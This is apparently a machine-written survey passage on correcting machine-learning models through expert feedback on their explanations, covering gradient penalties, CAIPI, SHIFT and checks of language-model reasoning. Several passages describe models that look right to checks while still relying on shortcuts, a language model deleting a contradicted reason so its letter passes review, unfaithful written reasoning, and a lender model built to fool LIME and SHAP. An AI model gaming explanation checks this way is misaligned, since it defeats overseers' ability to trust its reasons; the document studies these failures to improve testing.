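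Unlike hard constraints, soft constraints can also hide a model's reliance on the wrong feature. In the vessel study, the relationships between features were too complex for the experts to write down, so the researchers trained decision trees on the data and changed the features in those trees more often than the rest. If the model wrongly relies on a feature that the trees do not use, few of the neighbours will differ in that feature, so LORE is unlikely to detect that the model uses it. The same happens if experts choose the features, because they will choose the ones they think should matter.

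### How a plausible explanation can hide a fault

The main objection to correcting explanations is that it can hide a model's faults. A faithful explanation of a faulty model should look wrong, so experts who correct it to make it more sensible may also make it less faithful.

Sufficient reasons have the same problem. Suppose the correct model pays people who are over 60 and retired, while a faulty one pays anyone who is retired. If the official assumes that every retired person is over 60, "retired" is a sufficient reason under both models, so she cannot use it to tell which one she has. While the assumption holds, the two models decide every real claim the same way, but once people start retiring at 55, the faulty model will pay them.

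Constraints extracted from data make such a fault harder to notice. If the training data contain no retired people aged 60 or under, a program will infer that every retired person is over 60. But the model wasn't trained on any younger retired people either, so its outputs for them are unpredictable. The constraint excludes these people from the check, even though the check matters most for them.

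A constraint can make an explanation include facts the model never uses. Suppose a model approves payments only for married men. For a husband, the sufficient reason is "male and married". If we add the constraint that every husband is a married man, "husband" alone is sufficient, even if the model never uses that field. A program that favors short explanations will then select "husband", and an auditor who searches the explanations for "male" will not find it.

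In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model accepts anyone who meets at least two of three criteria, and everyone who fails the third criterion meets the other two. Failing the third criterion is then a sufficient reason for acceptance, although failing a criterion can only hurt an applicant. They also show that a constraint can remove features from an explanation even though the model uses them. If a model checks whether the number of yeses among three answers is odd, and the first two answers are always the same, then the third alone determines the result. They report that nothing like this second example occurred in their experiments.

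Ignoring constraints can also leave explanations open to manipulation. Yu and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to attacks that exploit unrealistic inputs. For example, a lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but treats impossible ones fairly, and a tool that mostly tests impossible applicants would make the model look fair. A check limited to possible applicants would not be vulnerable to this attack.

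The faithfulness of a corrected explanation depends mainly on what the expert used to correct it. Experts can legitimately use facts about which cases can occur, if those facts hold for the people the model will be applied to and not only for those in the training data. They should not rely on beliefs about what a good model would do, because corrections based on those beliefs would make every model look good. Someone also has to check the corrected explanation against the model's outputs, which a case-based justification does not require.

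The reader also needs to see the constraint, because "retired" alone is an accurate reason for an award only under the faulty model, while "retired, assuming that every retired person is over 60" is accurate under both models.

Even an explanation that passes all these checks describes only how the model treats the cases that the constraint allows. To find out whether the model uses age, the official has to submit a claim that violates the constraint, such as one from a retired 55-year-old. If the model approves the claim, improving the explanation will not help, and she needs to correct the model.

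## Correcting the model through feedback on its explanations

When an explanation shows that a model relies on the wrong thing, an expert can point this out, and her comment can be used to correct the model. This *explanation feedback* usually takes less knowledge than building a tailored training set, because the expert may have to comment on only one feature of one case. It comes in four main kinds.

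| The expert's comment | What she must know | What the correction requires |
|---|---|---|
| "This claim failed because of these facts." | Enough reasons to justify one decision | A learning program that accepts reasons as well as cases |
| "The model should not rely on this feature here." | One irrelevant feature | Control of the training, and a model whose output has measurable slopes |
| "Changing this feature would not change the right answer." | One irrelevant feature, and other realistic values for it | Control of the training |
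| "This internal feature has nothing to do with the task." | Enough to recognise an irrelevant concept when she sees it | Access to the model's internals |

An official who can only submit claims and read the answers cannot make these corrections herself and has to pass her comments on to whoever built the model.

The methods differ in how they treat features that the person giving feedback doesn't mention. Some leave those features alone, while others treat them as irrelevant, which is dangerous if that person doesn't know all the conditions.

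### Giving reasons only for the mistakes

*Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) extends CN2, a program that learns if-then rules, so that experts can attach reasons to individual cases. In its example, a bank gives credit to Mrs Brown, who is rich and blonde, and to Miss White, who is blonde and pays regularly, but not to grey-haired Mr Grey. CN2 could learn to lend to blondes. If the bank's manager adds that Mrs Brown got credit *because she is rich*, at least one rule that covers her must mention being rich. That rule may contain other conditions, so the manager doesn't have to know everything that matters.

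The program also chooses which cases the expert should explain. It repeatedly learns from 70% of its training cases, tests itself on the rest, and picks the case it gets wrong most often. The expert gives her reasons for that case, and the program learns again. This repeats until the program finds no more mistakes.

Možina and colleagues tried this on 2,400 claims for the hospital benefit, using 1,680 for learning and 720 for testing. Without any arguments, CN2 learned six rules for refusing claims and was 99% accurate. The rules for age, marriage, absence and capital were right or nearly right, apart from the later pension age for men. One rule covered a single pair of missed contribution years, another wrongly refused everyone over 89, and none used distance.

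According to the paper, the expert explained seven claims, although its step-by-step account lists six. The program then got all but one of the 720 test claims right. It had dropped the rule about people over 89 and learned both halves of the distance condition, with a limit of 735 instead of the 750 used in this version of the data.

Steging and colleagues describe that limit as the only flaw, but the final rules have two others. Of the 32 possible contribution records, 26 should lead to a refusal because the claimant missed at least two years. The rules catch 16 of these, up from 8 before the arguments, but only 2 of the 10 records with exactly two missed years. This barely affects the test accuracy, because so few ordinary claims fail on contributions alone.

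The expert's arguments were part of the problem, because giving more reasons than necessary can make a rule too narrow. A rule based on an argument has to include every reason in it. The expert's first argument listed three missed years, although any two would have been enough, and the final set still contains a rule that requires all three.

The other flaw is that the program never learned the later pension age for men, so it would pay a man of 62. Every man aged 60 to 64 in the training data also failed for some other reason, so none of the program's mistakes involved the pension age. An expert may therefore never get the chance to state a condition she knows. She could still find this fault by testing the rules on altered claims.

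The arguments helped more when the case data were unreliable. When Možina and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, CN2 was 88.7% accurate without arguments and 92.0% accurate with them. The arguments were still correct, so the experiment did not test what happens when the expert is wrong. Unreliable decisions are a problem in this field. Možina and colleagues quote a British parliamentary committee that found an error rate of 50% for one disability benefit.

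Experts may find it easier to say how two cases differ than to give a full reason for either. *Talking Back* (2025) discusses a system that questions a new label if it seems to conflict with the label of a similar case. The paper suggests letting the user reply that one property is much larger in the new case. An official might say, for example, that two claimants have the same record but one lives much further from the hospital. The paper points out that splitting this reply into two separate reasons would lose information, because the comparison also reflects what the cases have in common.

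### Penalising reliance on irrelevant features

A neural network has no readable rules to which an expert could attach a reason. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead penalise the network during training for relying on features that the expert has marked as irrelevant. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss as small as possible:

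$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

- The first term measures wrong answers. $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct outcome of case $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to that outcome. The term gets smaller as the network gives more probability to the correct outcomes.
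- The second term measures wrong reasons. The derivative is a slope, which tells us how quickly the network's output changes when feature $d$ of case $n$ changes slightly. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert marked that feature as irrelevant in that case, and 0 if she did not.
- The third term keeps the parameters small, a common precaution against learning accidental patterns.

The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the last two terms.

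Suppose the official marks hair colour as irrelevant but says nothing about contributions, because she has never heard of that rule. $A_{nd}$ is then 0 for contributions, so the network incurs no penalty however much it uses them, and it can still learn the rule from the data.

She can also mark a feature as irrelevant in some cases but not in others. For example, she could mark sex as irrelevant for an 84-year-old claimant but not for a 62-year-old.

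*Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which an expert's silence has the opposite effect. Experts highlight the words that justify a label, and training penalises the network for using any others. Training also pushes the network to be less certain when the highlighted words are removed. If the official highlighted every relevant fact she knew, this method would teach the network to ignore contributions. For texts without highlights, the method favours explanations that rely on few words.

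Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on pictures of handwritten digits. They added a small grey patch to a randomly chosen corner of each training picture, with a shade that revealed the digit. In the test pictures, the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on pictures without patches. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, the test score returned to about the level without patches.

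The usual way to choose $\lambda_1$ is to try several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this method will favour a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the terms for wrong answers and wrong reasons are of similar size.

The penalty can work even if the expert cannot say what a good explanation would look like. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves exposed to a fungus. Only about half of the exposed samples had visible spots, and even an expert could not be sure what to look for in the others. One network, which used images with many wavelengths of light, scored 99%, but heatmaps suggested that it recognised exposed leaves by the gel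 they were lying on.

A plant physiologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification. The researchers applied this judgement to every image and retrained the network with a penalty on gradients at one of its last layers. Its accuracy fell to 95%, but the heatmaps now highlighted the leaf, often at the diseased spots. The network could still classify samples that had no visible symptoms.

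Some knowledge can't be expressed by marking a feature as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues mention a model that predicted a *lower* risk for pneumonia patients if they had asthma, because those patients had received better care. A doctor would know that asthma raises the risk. If she marked asthma as irrelevant, the model would stop lowering the predicted risk for these patients, but it would not learn to raise it. Ross and colleagues suggest that future versions also let experts state the direction of an effect.

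Li, Ma and Peng (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, saved experts' time by having GPT-4 write the rationales. It listed more than 4,000 visual attributes, such as the colour of a robin's breast, for 1,000 image categories. They trained an image model to link different attributes to different parts of the picture. They report gains of up to 10.1% in accuracy over earlier models, and of 7.5% in locating the attributes. Four people, mostly graduate students, rated samples of the attributes highly, but only GPT-4 models rated the full set. Most people can check what a robin looks like, so the study is weak evidence about fields where even specialists have gaps in their knowledge.

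### Training several models and letting an expert choose

Experts who cannot say in advance which features are irrelevant may still recognise a bad rationale when they see one. For this situation, Ross and colleagues train a series of models that are meant to have different rationales:

1. They train a model in the usual way.
2. For each training case, they mark the features with the steepest slopes, usually those with at least 67% of the largest slope.
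3. They train a new model with a penalty on the marked features.
4. They add the new model's steepest features to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert then looks at the models and chooses one. She can also concentrate on the cases about which they disagree.

A test of this method used small coloured pictures that could be classified correctly by either of two rules. In one class, all four corners had the same colour and the three middle squares of the top row had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners. The second network in the series used the top row, and the third learned no other rule that worked.

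On the digits with grey patches, the second network in the series reached normal accuracy without any human input about the patches. By the end of the series, the networks had begun to use the patches again in some cases, so a later model is not necessarily better than an earlier one.

This method works best if the data contain several rationales, each sufficient on its own. The hospital benefit has only one correct rationale, which combines all six conditions. If the first network relies heavily on marriage and capital, the method penalizes the second for using them, although any good model must use both. The official might then have to choose between networks that each leave out an important condition.

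Since networks with similar attributions can follow different rules, she should also test each one on altered claims before choosing.

### Adding examples in which the shortcut varies

Another way to discourage a shortcut is to change the training data so that it no longer predicts the label. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, do this by adding altered copies of the training cases. Their method, CAIPI, works like this:

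1. The program selects a case, predicts its label, and explains the prediction with LIME.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label.
3. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes an irrelevant feature, the user points to that feature.
4. The program makes several copies of the case, changes the irrelevant feature in each, and keeps the label.
5. It adds the copies to the training data, retrains the model, and starts again.

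For example, if a model approves a claim partly because of the claimant's hair colour, CAIPI adds copies of the claim to the training data with other hair colours, also labelled as approved.

We can see why this should help from a model that adds up two features, with output $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Suppose two copies of a case have the same $x_1$ but different values of the irrelevant feature, $x_2$ and $x_2'$. If the model must give both the same output, then

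$$w_2(x_2 - x_2') = 0$$

so $w_2$ must be 0, and the model ignores the feature. In practice, training usually requires only that both copies get the right label, which is less strict. The model can keep a small $w_2$ as long as it never changes a decision on the copies.

Teso and Kersting used pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey patches. Without corrections, their network scored 48% on test pictures with random patches. CAIPI raised this to 82% by adding one altered copy of every training picture, and to 85% by adding three, the same score as the slope penalty. CAIPI also works with any model that can be retrained.

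Feedback cannot make a model learn a rule that its design makes hard to represent. Another experiment used the coloured pictures with two rules and simple linear classifiers. The corrections moved one classifier towards the chosen rule but had little effect on another, which was poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few features.

The researchers also applied CAIPI to the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity. The explanations improved when compared with a list of "relevant" words, but a statistical program had chosen those words, which made up about a fifth of the vocabulary. The improvement therefore shows that the model moved towards the list, but not that a person would have agreed with it. In all these experiments, they simulated the feedback and assumed that it was correct and complete.

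Real experts would also have to know which changes are possible. The claimant's postcode is irrelevant to the benefit, for instance, but changing it without changing the distance to the hospital produces a claim that could not exist. If the official changed the distance as well, the correct label might change too, and the copied label would then be wrong.

CAIPI is similar to adding claims that break a known condition, except that the official changes a feature that doesn't matter and keeps the claim's label, instead of changing one that matters and relabeling the claim.

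### Removing concepts inside the model

Often the irrelevant information is a concept that no single input feature represents. For example, pronouns and first names in a biography can both indicate gender, so an expert might have to mark hundreds of words to stop a model from using gender.

One solution is a *concept bottleneck model*, which first describes each case in terms of a fixed list of concepts and then bases its output on that description alone. An expert can remove a concept from the list. But the model is limited to the concepts that someone thought to include. If the official drew up the list without knowing about contributions, the model could not properly take them into account.

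Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, start instead from the features a language model has already learned, and let a person remove the irrelevant ones. They call their method SHIFT. When the model reads a text, its internal state $\mathbf{x}$ is a long list of numbers that mean little individually. A second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, rewrites this state as

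$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the pattern of numbers for feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that feature's strength in this text, which is zero for most features. The term $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is what the features don't capture. Many of these features are fairly easy to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of features a user might remove.

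SHIFT estimates how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were set to zero, and selects the features with the largest effects. A person then looks at the texts in which each selected feature is strongest, and at the words whose probability changes most when it is removed. The person decides which features are irrelevant, and the program sets those to zero. Marks and colleagues sometimes retrain the classifier afterwards.

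Researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so no training example could show that classifying by gender alone was wrong. SHIFT found 67 influential features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant.

The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Let $P$ be the percentage of answers that match the profession, and $G$ the percentage that match the gender if we read "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". The accuracy is $P + G - 50$ for people who fit the pattern in the training data and $P - G + 50$ for people who break it. The last two columns of the table come from these formulas and the published values of $P$ and $G$.

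| Classifier | All biographies | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The original classifier was wrong about three quarters of the people who broke the pattern. SHIFT corrected most of these errors. After retraining on the same one-sided data, the classifier did about as well overall as one trained on balanced data. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text only by how closely it matches a list of concepts, also helped, but less.

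Marks and colleagues found that the human judgements gave the same overall accuracy as a program that used the gender labels of the balanced data to choose the 55 features most responsible for the shortcut. They could not judge individual neurons in this way, because almost none had a meaning they could recognise.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" claims that SHIFT can remove an unwanted signal even if nobody knows beforehand what the signal is. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the people who judged the features had also designed the data and knew that the problem was gender. An expert who had not suspected gender might still have noticed dozens of features about women, but might not recognise a less familiar shortcut.

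Later work has mostly left this question open. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a program and uses SHIFT to measure the quality of autoencoders. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does the same on the biographies, choosing the features that best predict gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also chooses the features automatically, by their effect on the classifier's use of gender. All these programs work only if the shortcut is already known. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT, concept bottleneck probing and a newer method on three language models, with people choosing the features. But it again uses the biographies, and the people look specifically for features related to gender.

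SHIFT requires full access to the model and an autoencoder trained on it, which takes considerable resources to produce. SHIFT also cannot remove what the autoencoder fails to capture, which in the experiments of Marks and colleagues was between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's internal states.

### When a corrected model only looks right

The main objection to penalties is that they act on an explanation, so the network may learn to produce a better explanation while still using the shortcut. This is possible even when the explanation is an exact slope. Suppose an X-ray either has a hospital tag ($x = 1$) or does not ($x = 0$), and the probability that the network gives to a diagnosis is

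$$p(x) = 0.1 + 0.8\,(3x^2 - 2x^3)$$

The probability is 0.1 without the tag and 0.9 with it, so the tag reverses the diagnosis. But the slope, $4.8x(1-x)$, is zero at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so the penalty on the tag and its score in a slope-based explanation are both zero for every real X-ray. Slopes are faithful to the model only for very small changes, although Ross and colleagues say they are necessarily faithful.

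Their own test on digits avoids this problem because it measures accuracy on pictures with random patches. A network that still relied on the patches would have done badly, whatever its explanations looked like. One experiment by Schramowski and colleagues is less convincing. Their network recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. After correction, its accuracy on all the photographs fell from 78% to 73%, and its heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag. But the heatmaps showed slopes, the kind of quantity that the training had penalised. A better test would be to paste the tag onto pictures of dogs and count how many the network classified as horses.

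They did run a test like this on the sugar beet leaves, replacing the background of each test image with a uniform colour, either the average of the background or the average of the whole image. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the network that used many wavelengths. Guessing would score 50.

| Test images | Uncorrected network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99 | 95 |
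| Average background colour | 81 | 87 |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50 | 82 |

The correction made the network less dependent on the gel. It may not have removed the dependence completely, because a network that ignored the background should have stayed at 95%. The artificial colours may also have lowered its score in some other way. The uncorrected network scored very differently on the two colours, so a tester should try more than one replacement colour.

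Schramowski and colleagues also corrected a network that used ordinary colour images, but none of the settings they tried made it ignore the background completely. Its accuracy fell by two points after correction, from 89% to 87%, while the other network lost four points. The smaller loss may simply mean that the colour-image network was still using part of the shortcut.

The expert can test a corrected model with the same check as for hair colour, by changing only the feature she objected to. The model's answer should stay the same. If possible, she should give that feature a value that went with a different label in the training data. She should also try kinds of changes that the correction did not use, since a model trained on copies with random grey patches may have learned to ignore only patches like those.

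A model can also replace a forbidden feature with a related one. If someone penalises the use of pronouns, the biography classifier can still infer gender from first names. This would show up on a balanced set of biographies, where the classifier's answers would still match gender more than half of the time, but not in a test that only changes the pronouns. In SHIFT's results table, reliance on gender appears as a gap between the last two columns. The gap was four percentage points even after retraining, so the classifier may still have been using gender slightly.

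The explanations that start the process can be wrong too. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes faithful explanations, and *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) repeats a warning that methods like CAIPI can depend on fragile and unfaithful ones. If an explanation wrongly includes hair colour, the expert's objection does little harm, because the model should ignore hair colour anyway. If an explanation omits a shortcut that the model uses, the expert can't see it to object, and the model keeps using it.

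Testing matters even more because better explanations make people trust a model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same sequence of predictions with and without explanations. Without explanations, 35% believed the model had learned the right rule, but 65% did when the explanations came to match that rule. If a penalty improves only the explanations, users are likely to become more confident in a model whose predictions are still based on the wrong reasons.

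## Checking the written reasoning of language models

A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can explain its answers in prose, and many of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Such an explanation contains many separate claims, so an expert can check the ones she knows about and leave the rest. But the model produces its reasons the same way as any other text, so they may have little to do with how it reached the answer.

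Suppose a language model handles claims for the hospital benefit and drafts this letter:

> Mrs Reed is 62, so she has reached pensionable age. She has the four years of contributions she needs. Her savings of £3,400 are below the limit. Her husband is an out-patient at a hospital 70 miles away, which is far enough. She therefore qualifies.

The official who has never heard of the contributions rule can check the letter in four steps:

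1. Split it into claims that each make sense on their own.
2. Match each claim to the rule or record that bears on it.
3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered.
4. Give the marks to the model and ask it to revise the letter.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At 62, Mrs Reed has reached pensionable age. | Supported | The age for women is 60. |
| She needs four years of contributions and has them. | Not covered | The official knows of no such rule. |
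| Savings of £3,400 are below the limit. | Contradicted | The limit is £3,000. |
| For an out-patient, 70 miles is far enough. | Supported | The minimum is 50 miles. |
| She qualifies. | Contradicted | Her savings are too high. |

The model should respond by changing the award to a refusal. If it instead deletes the sentence about savings and keeps the award, every remaining reason will pass. To catch this, the official also has to check her own list of conditions for any that the letter leaves out. The original letter already left out whether Mrs Reed is in the UK.

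### Checking whether each step follows

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of check. A language model translates each reasoning step into a logical formula $F_i$, and a logic solver compares it with $\mathcal{F}$, the set of statements established so far.

- If $\mathcal{F} \models F_i$, meaning that the step follows from what is already established, the program accepts it.
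- If $\mathcal{F} \models \neg F_i$, the step contradicts what is already established.
- If neither holds, a language model looks for missing premises $P$ in the question, in a source document or in common sense. The program accepts the step if $\mathcal{F} \cup \{P\} \models F_i$, and otherwise marks it "ungrounded", which corresponds to "not covered".

Steps that the model cannot translate get a separate mark.

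One of their examples concerns Charlie, who was born in 2005, and a benefit for people under 21 who live with a parent. The reasoning includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". This doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so the program adds a premise from common sense:

$$\text{age in year } y \;\le\; y - \text{year of birth}$$

Feng and colleagues write that if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", this premise would have contradicted it. This is wrong because someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. With this premise alone, the program can show only that the false step is ungrounded. To refute it, the program would also need the rule that a person's age is *at least* $y - \text{year of birth} - 1$, which makes Charlie at least 17.

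They tested the program with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of artificial puzzles whose rules all appear in the question. BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about US tax law. An explanation passes only if every step passes. The figures are percentages, and those in the last column are calculated from the published ones.

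| Questions | Explanations that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 60.8 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 78.8 |

Feng and colleagues call passing the check a strong predictor of a correct answer, which is true for the puzzles, but on the biomedical questions passing made a difference of less than four percentage points.

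On both the biomedical and the tax questions, at least 60% of all answers were right but had explanations that failed the program's check. Some of that reasoning may have been sound, because the program can also fail a step if it translates the step badly or doesn't find the right premise. The most common fault was an ungrounded step.

Written reasoning omits many of its premises. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for missing premises, only 0.6% to 3.3% of explanations passed. The missing premises are useful to an expert because they show what she has to accept if she accepts the argument. For instance, the conclusion that Mrs Reed qualifies might depend on the premise that every woman over 60 with a husband in a distant hospital qualifies. An official who knows about the capital limit would reject that premise immediately.

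Someone needs to read the premises. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the solver proves only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises. It cannot guarantee that the premises are true or that the translation matches the prose. A second language model judged 93% of the common-sense premises for the biomedical questions acceptable, but only 84% of those for tax law.

### When experts supply only some of the rules

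VeriCoT searches for the knowledge it needs. In *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), experts write the rules themselves, and a program applies them to a language model's output while the model is in use. For example, a Singapore transport regulation against chewing gum becomes

$$\text{InRailway}(x) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{ChewGum}(x)$$

with a plain-English description of each condition. A language model reads the text and marks each condition as true, false or unknown for each person in it. The program then draws the conclusions. Unlike the Article 6 code described earlier, it does not fill gaps with a default.

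A research scientist took three days to write rules for 31 of the 53 regulations. Zhang and colleagues then tested 13 language models on about 300 short scenarios. GPT-4.1 found 57.7% of the violations by itself and 81.1% with the rule checker. But they counted a violation as found if either the model or the checker reported it, so adding the checker could not lower the detection rate or the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate rose for six models. The size of that increase is uncertain because so few scenarios were free of violations that a single false alarm changed the rate by about four percentage points.

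In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed more clearly how incomplete knowledge limits a checker. They took 40 school examination questions about inequalities and wrote rules for three common errors: factorising wrongly, analysing the intervals wrongly and forgetting to check the endpoints. Twelve models produced a total of 144 wrong solutions.

| | Number of solutions |
|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 144 |
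| Wrong solutions containing one of the three errors | 61 |
| Caught with DeepSeek-V3 reading the solutions | 45 |
| Caught with Qwen 2.5 (32B) reading the solutions | 23 |

The rules did not cover 83 of the wrong solutions, or 58%. The checker caught about three quarters of the rest when the better model read the solutions, and fewer than half when the other one did. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the checker caught up to 52.2% of a model's wrong solutions, but that figure comes from the model that made the most mistakes, many of them of the three kinds covered. Across all twelve models combined, the checker caught at most 31%. The experiment included only wrong solutions, so it didn't measure how often the checker would object to a right one.

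A program can use some rules to find a model's errors without having the correct answers. For example, if $x > y$ and $z > 0$, then $xz > yz$. The program can prompt a model to say which of two numbers is larger, multiply both by ten, and repeat the question. As in the metamorphic tests described earlier, conflicting answers show that at least one is wrong, but not which. DeepSeek-V3 gave conflicting answers on 31 of 100 such questions, and in five of those its first answer was right.

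### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

An argument can be logical and still use reasons that no specialist would consider. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures *expert alignment*, the extent to which an explanation uses the criteria that experts would use. It covers seven tasks in medicine, psychology and cosmology. For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and experts removed the bad ones and added any that were missing. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that being over 65 raises the risk.

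A language model splits each explanation into claims and groups them by criterion. It then gives each group a score $a$: 1 if the claims fully capture the criterion, 0.5 if they partly do, and 0 if they misstate or contradict it. "The patient is at risk because she is 72" scores 1. "She is at risk because she is 64" may score 0.5, because age is relevant but the cut-off is wrong. If $G_k$ is the group of claims about criterion $k$, the score of an explanation with $n$ claims is

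$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{k:\,c_i \in G_k} a(G_k, k)$$

so each claim $c_i$ gets the best score of any group it belongs to. A claim that belongs to no group scores 0.

This means that contradicting the experts and mentioning something missing from their list both score 0, while leaving out a criterion is not penalized. By contrast, *node coverage*, one part of a score in *MedCEG* (2025), penalizes omissions but not additions. It splits medical reasoning into small statements and measures the share of the essential ones that appear.

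Suppose the official uses both measures, and her list contains every condition for the benefit except contributions. Three letters correctly state the following conditions, with one claim for each condition.

| Conditions in the letter | Share of its claims on her list | Share of her list that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 5/6 | 5/5 |
| All except contributions | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Age only | 1/1 | 1/5 |

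Only the first letter is complete, but it scores lower than the second on one measure and the same on the other. If she trained a model to score well on the first measure, she would be teaching it to leave out contributions.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in January 2026. When simply asked for an answer and an explanation, the models scored between 0.87 and 0.92 for identifying the emotion in an online comment, but only between 0.36 and 0.56 for predicting sepsis. The models may have used poor reasons for their sepsis predictions, or good ones that were not on the list. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that few experts validated each list.

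Asking the models to question their own reasoning often lowered their scores. For GPT-5.2-Pro on the emotion task, the average fell from 0.91 to 0.73. The reasoning didn't necessarily get worse, because the measure gives 0 to speculative claims, and a model that questions itself will probably make more of them.

Many medical systems use scores like these as rewards to train a model to produce reasoning that passes the check. For example, *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step against standards from evidence-based medicine, such as how well the model appraises the evidence it has found. *MedGuideX* (2026) turns clinical guidelines into programs and runs them to verify the model's reasoning.

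Such training can penalise good reasoning if the reference is incomplete. According to *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026), different guidelines can reach the same clinical conclusion by different routes, so a reward based on one route penalises valid reasoning that follows another. Labelling every step as either right or wrong can cause a similar problem. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests models that score each step of medical reasoning, including the 2025 system Med-PRM. A step counts as right if the model puts the probability that it is right at 0.5 or higher, and as wrong otherwise. There is no label for a step that is not covered, so a model without the relevant knowledge still has to approve or reject it.

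### What revision changes

Revising an explanation can improve it without improving the answer. When Feng and colleagues gave the model the results of the logical check and asked it to try again, the share of explanations that passed rose from 45% to 60% on the puzzles and from 15% to 25% on tax law. The share of correct answers fell by 1.7 percentage points on the puzzles and rose by 1.4 on tax law.

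In *GIER* (2025), Dewri gives a language model descriptions of faults to look for, such as incomplete evidence, but no examples or corrections. Over five rounds, the model scores its own answer for each fault, explains the scores and revises the answer. Dewri tested the method on 100 cases per task.

In one task, GPT-4.1 had to decide whether the summary of a scientific paper supported a claim, and quote the evidence. Each known line of evidence consisted of one or more sentences, and counted as found if the model quoted at least part of every sentence in it. The model became much better at justifying its decisions, finding 85% of these lines instead of 63%, although the accuracy of the decisions hardly changed, rising from 91% to 92%.

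In another task, the model had to find the sentences in a privacy policy that answered a question, or recognise that the policy contained no answer. After revision, it found 66% of the relevant sentences, up from 44%. But only 53% of the sentences it chose were relevant, down from 68%, and its accuracy at recognising which questions the policy could answer fell from 70% to 63%. This result does not fit Dewri's summary that the method works "without degrading task accuracy". A model that looks for missing evidence may start to select irrelevant sentences, even when the policy contains no answer.

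*CaDO* (Yu and Luo, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which a program makes a change only when there are firm grounds for it. The program repairs data used to train models in causal reasoning. These data often contain right answers with bad reasons. In CLadder, a popular dataset, 2,766 of the 8,532 written explanations contain an arithmetic error of more than 0.05, although very few final answers are wrong.

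In one of their examples, the chance of scurvy is 82% for patients who eat no citrus fruit and 37% for those who do. The question is whether eating citrus lowers the chance. A deliberately corrupted explanation calculates 0.37 − 0.82 as 0.45 instead of −0.45 and concludes that citrus does not help.

To repair an example like this, a language model translates the question into a formal causal problem without seeing the recorded answer. A program then calculates the answer using the rules of causal inference. It replaces the recorded answer only if all of these conditions hold:

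- Three separate translations agree, and the translation uses the numbers and names in the text.
- All applicable formulas give nearly the same result, and rounding in the stated numbers could not change the answer.
- A language model finds the translation faithful to the text, and a fresh translation leads to the same answer.

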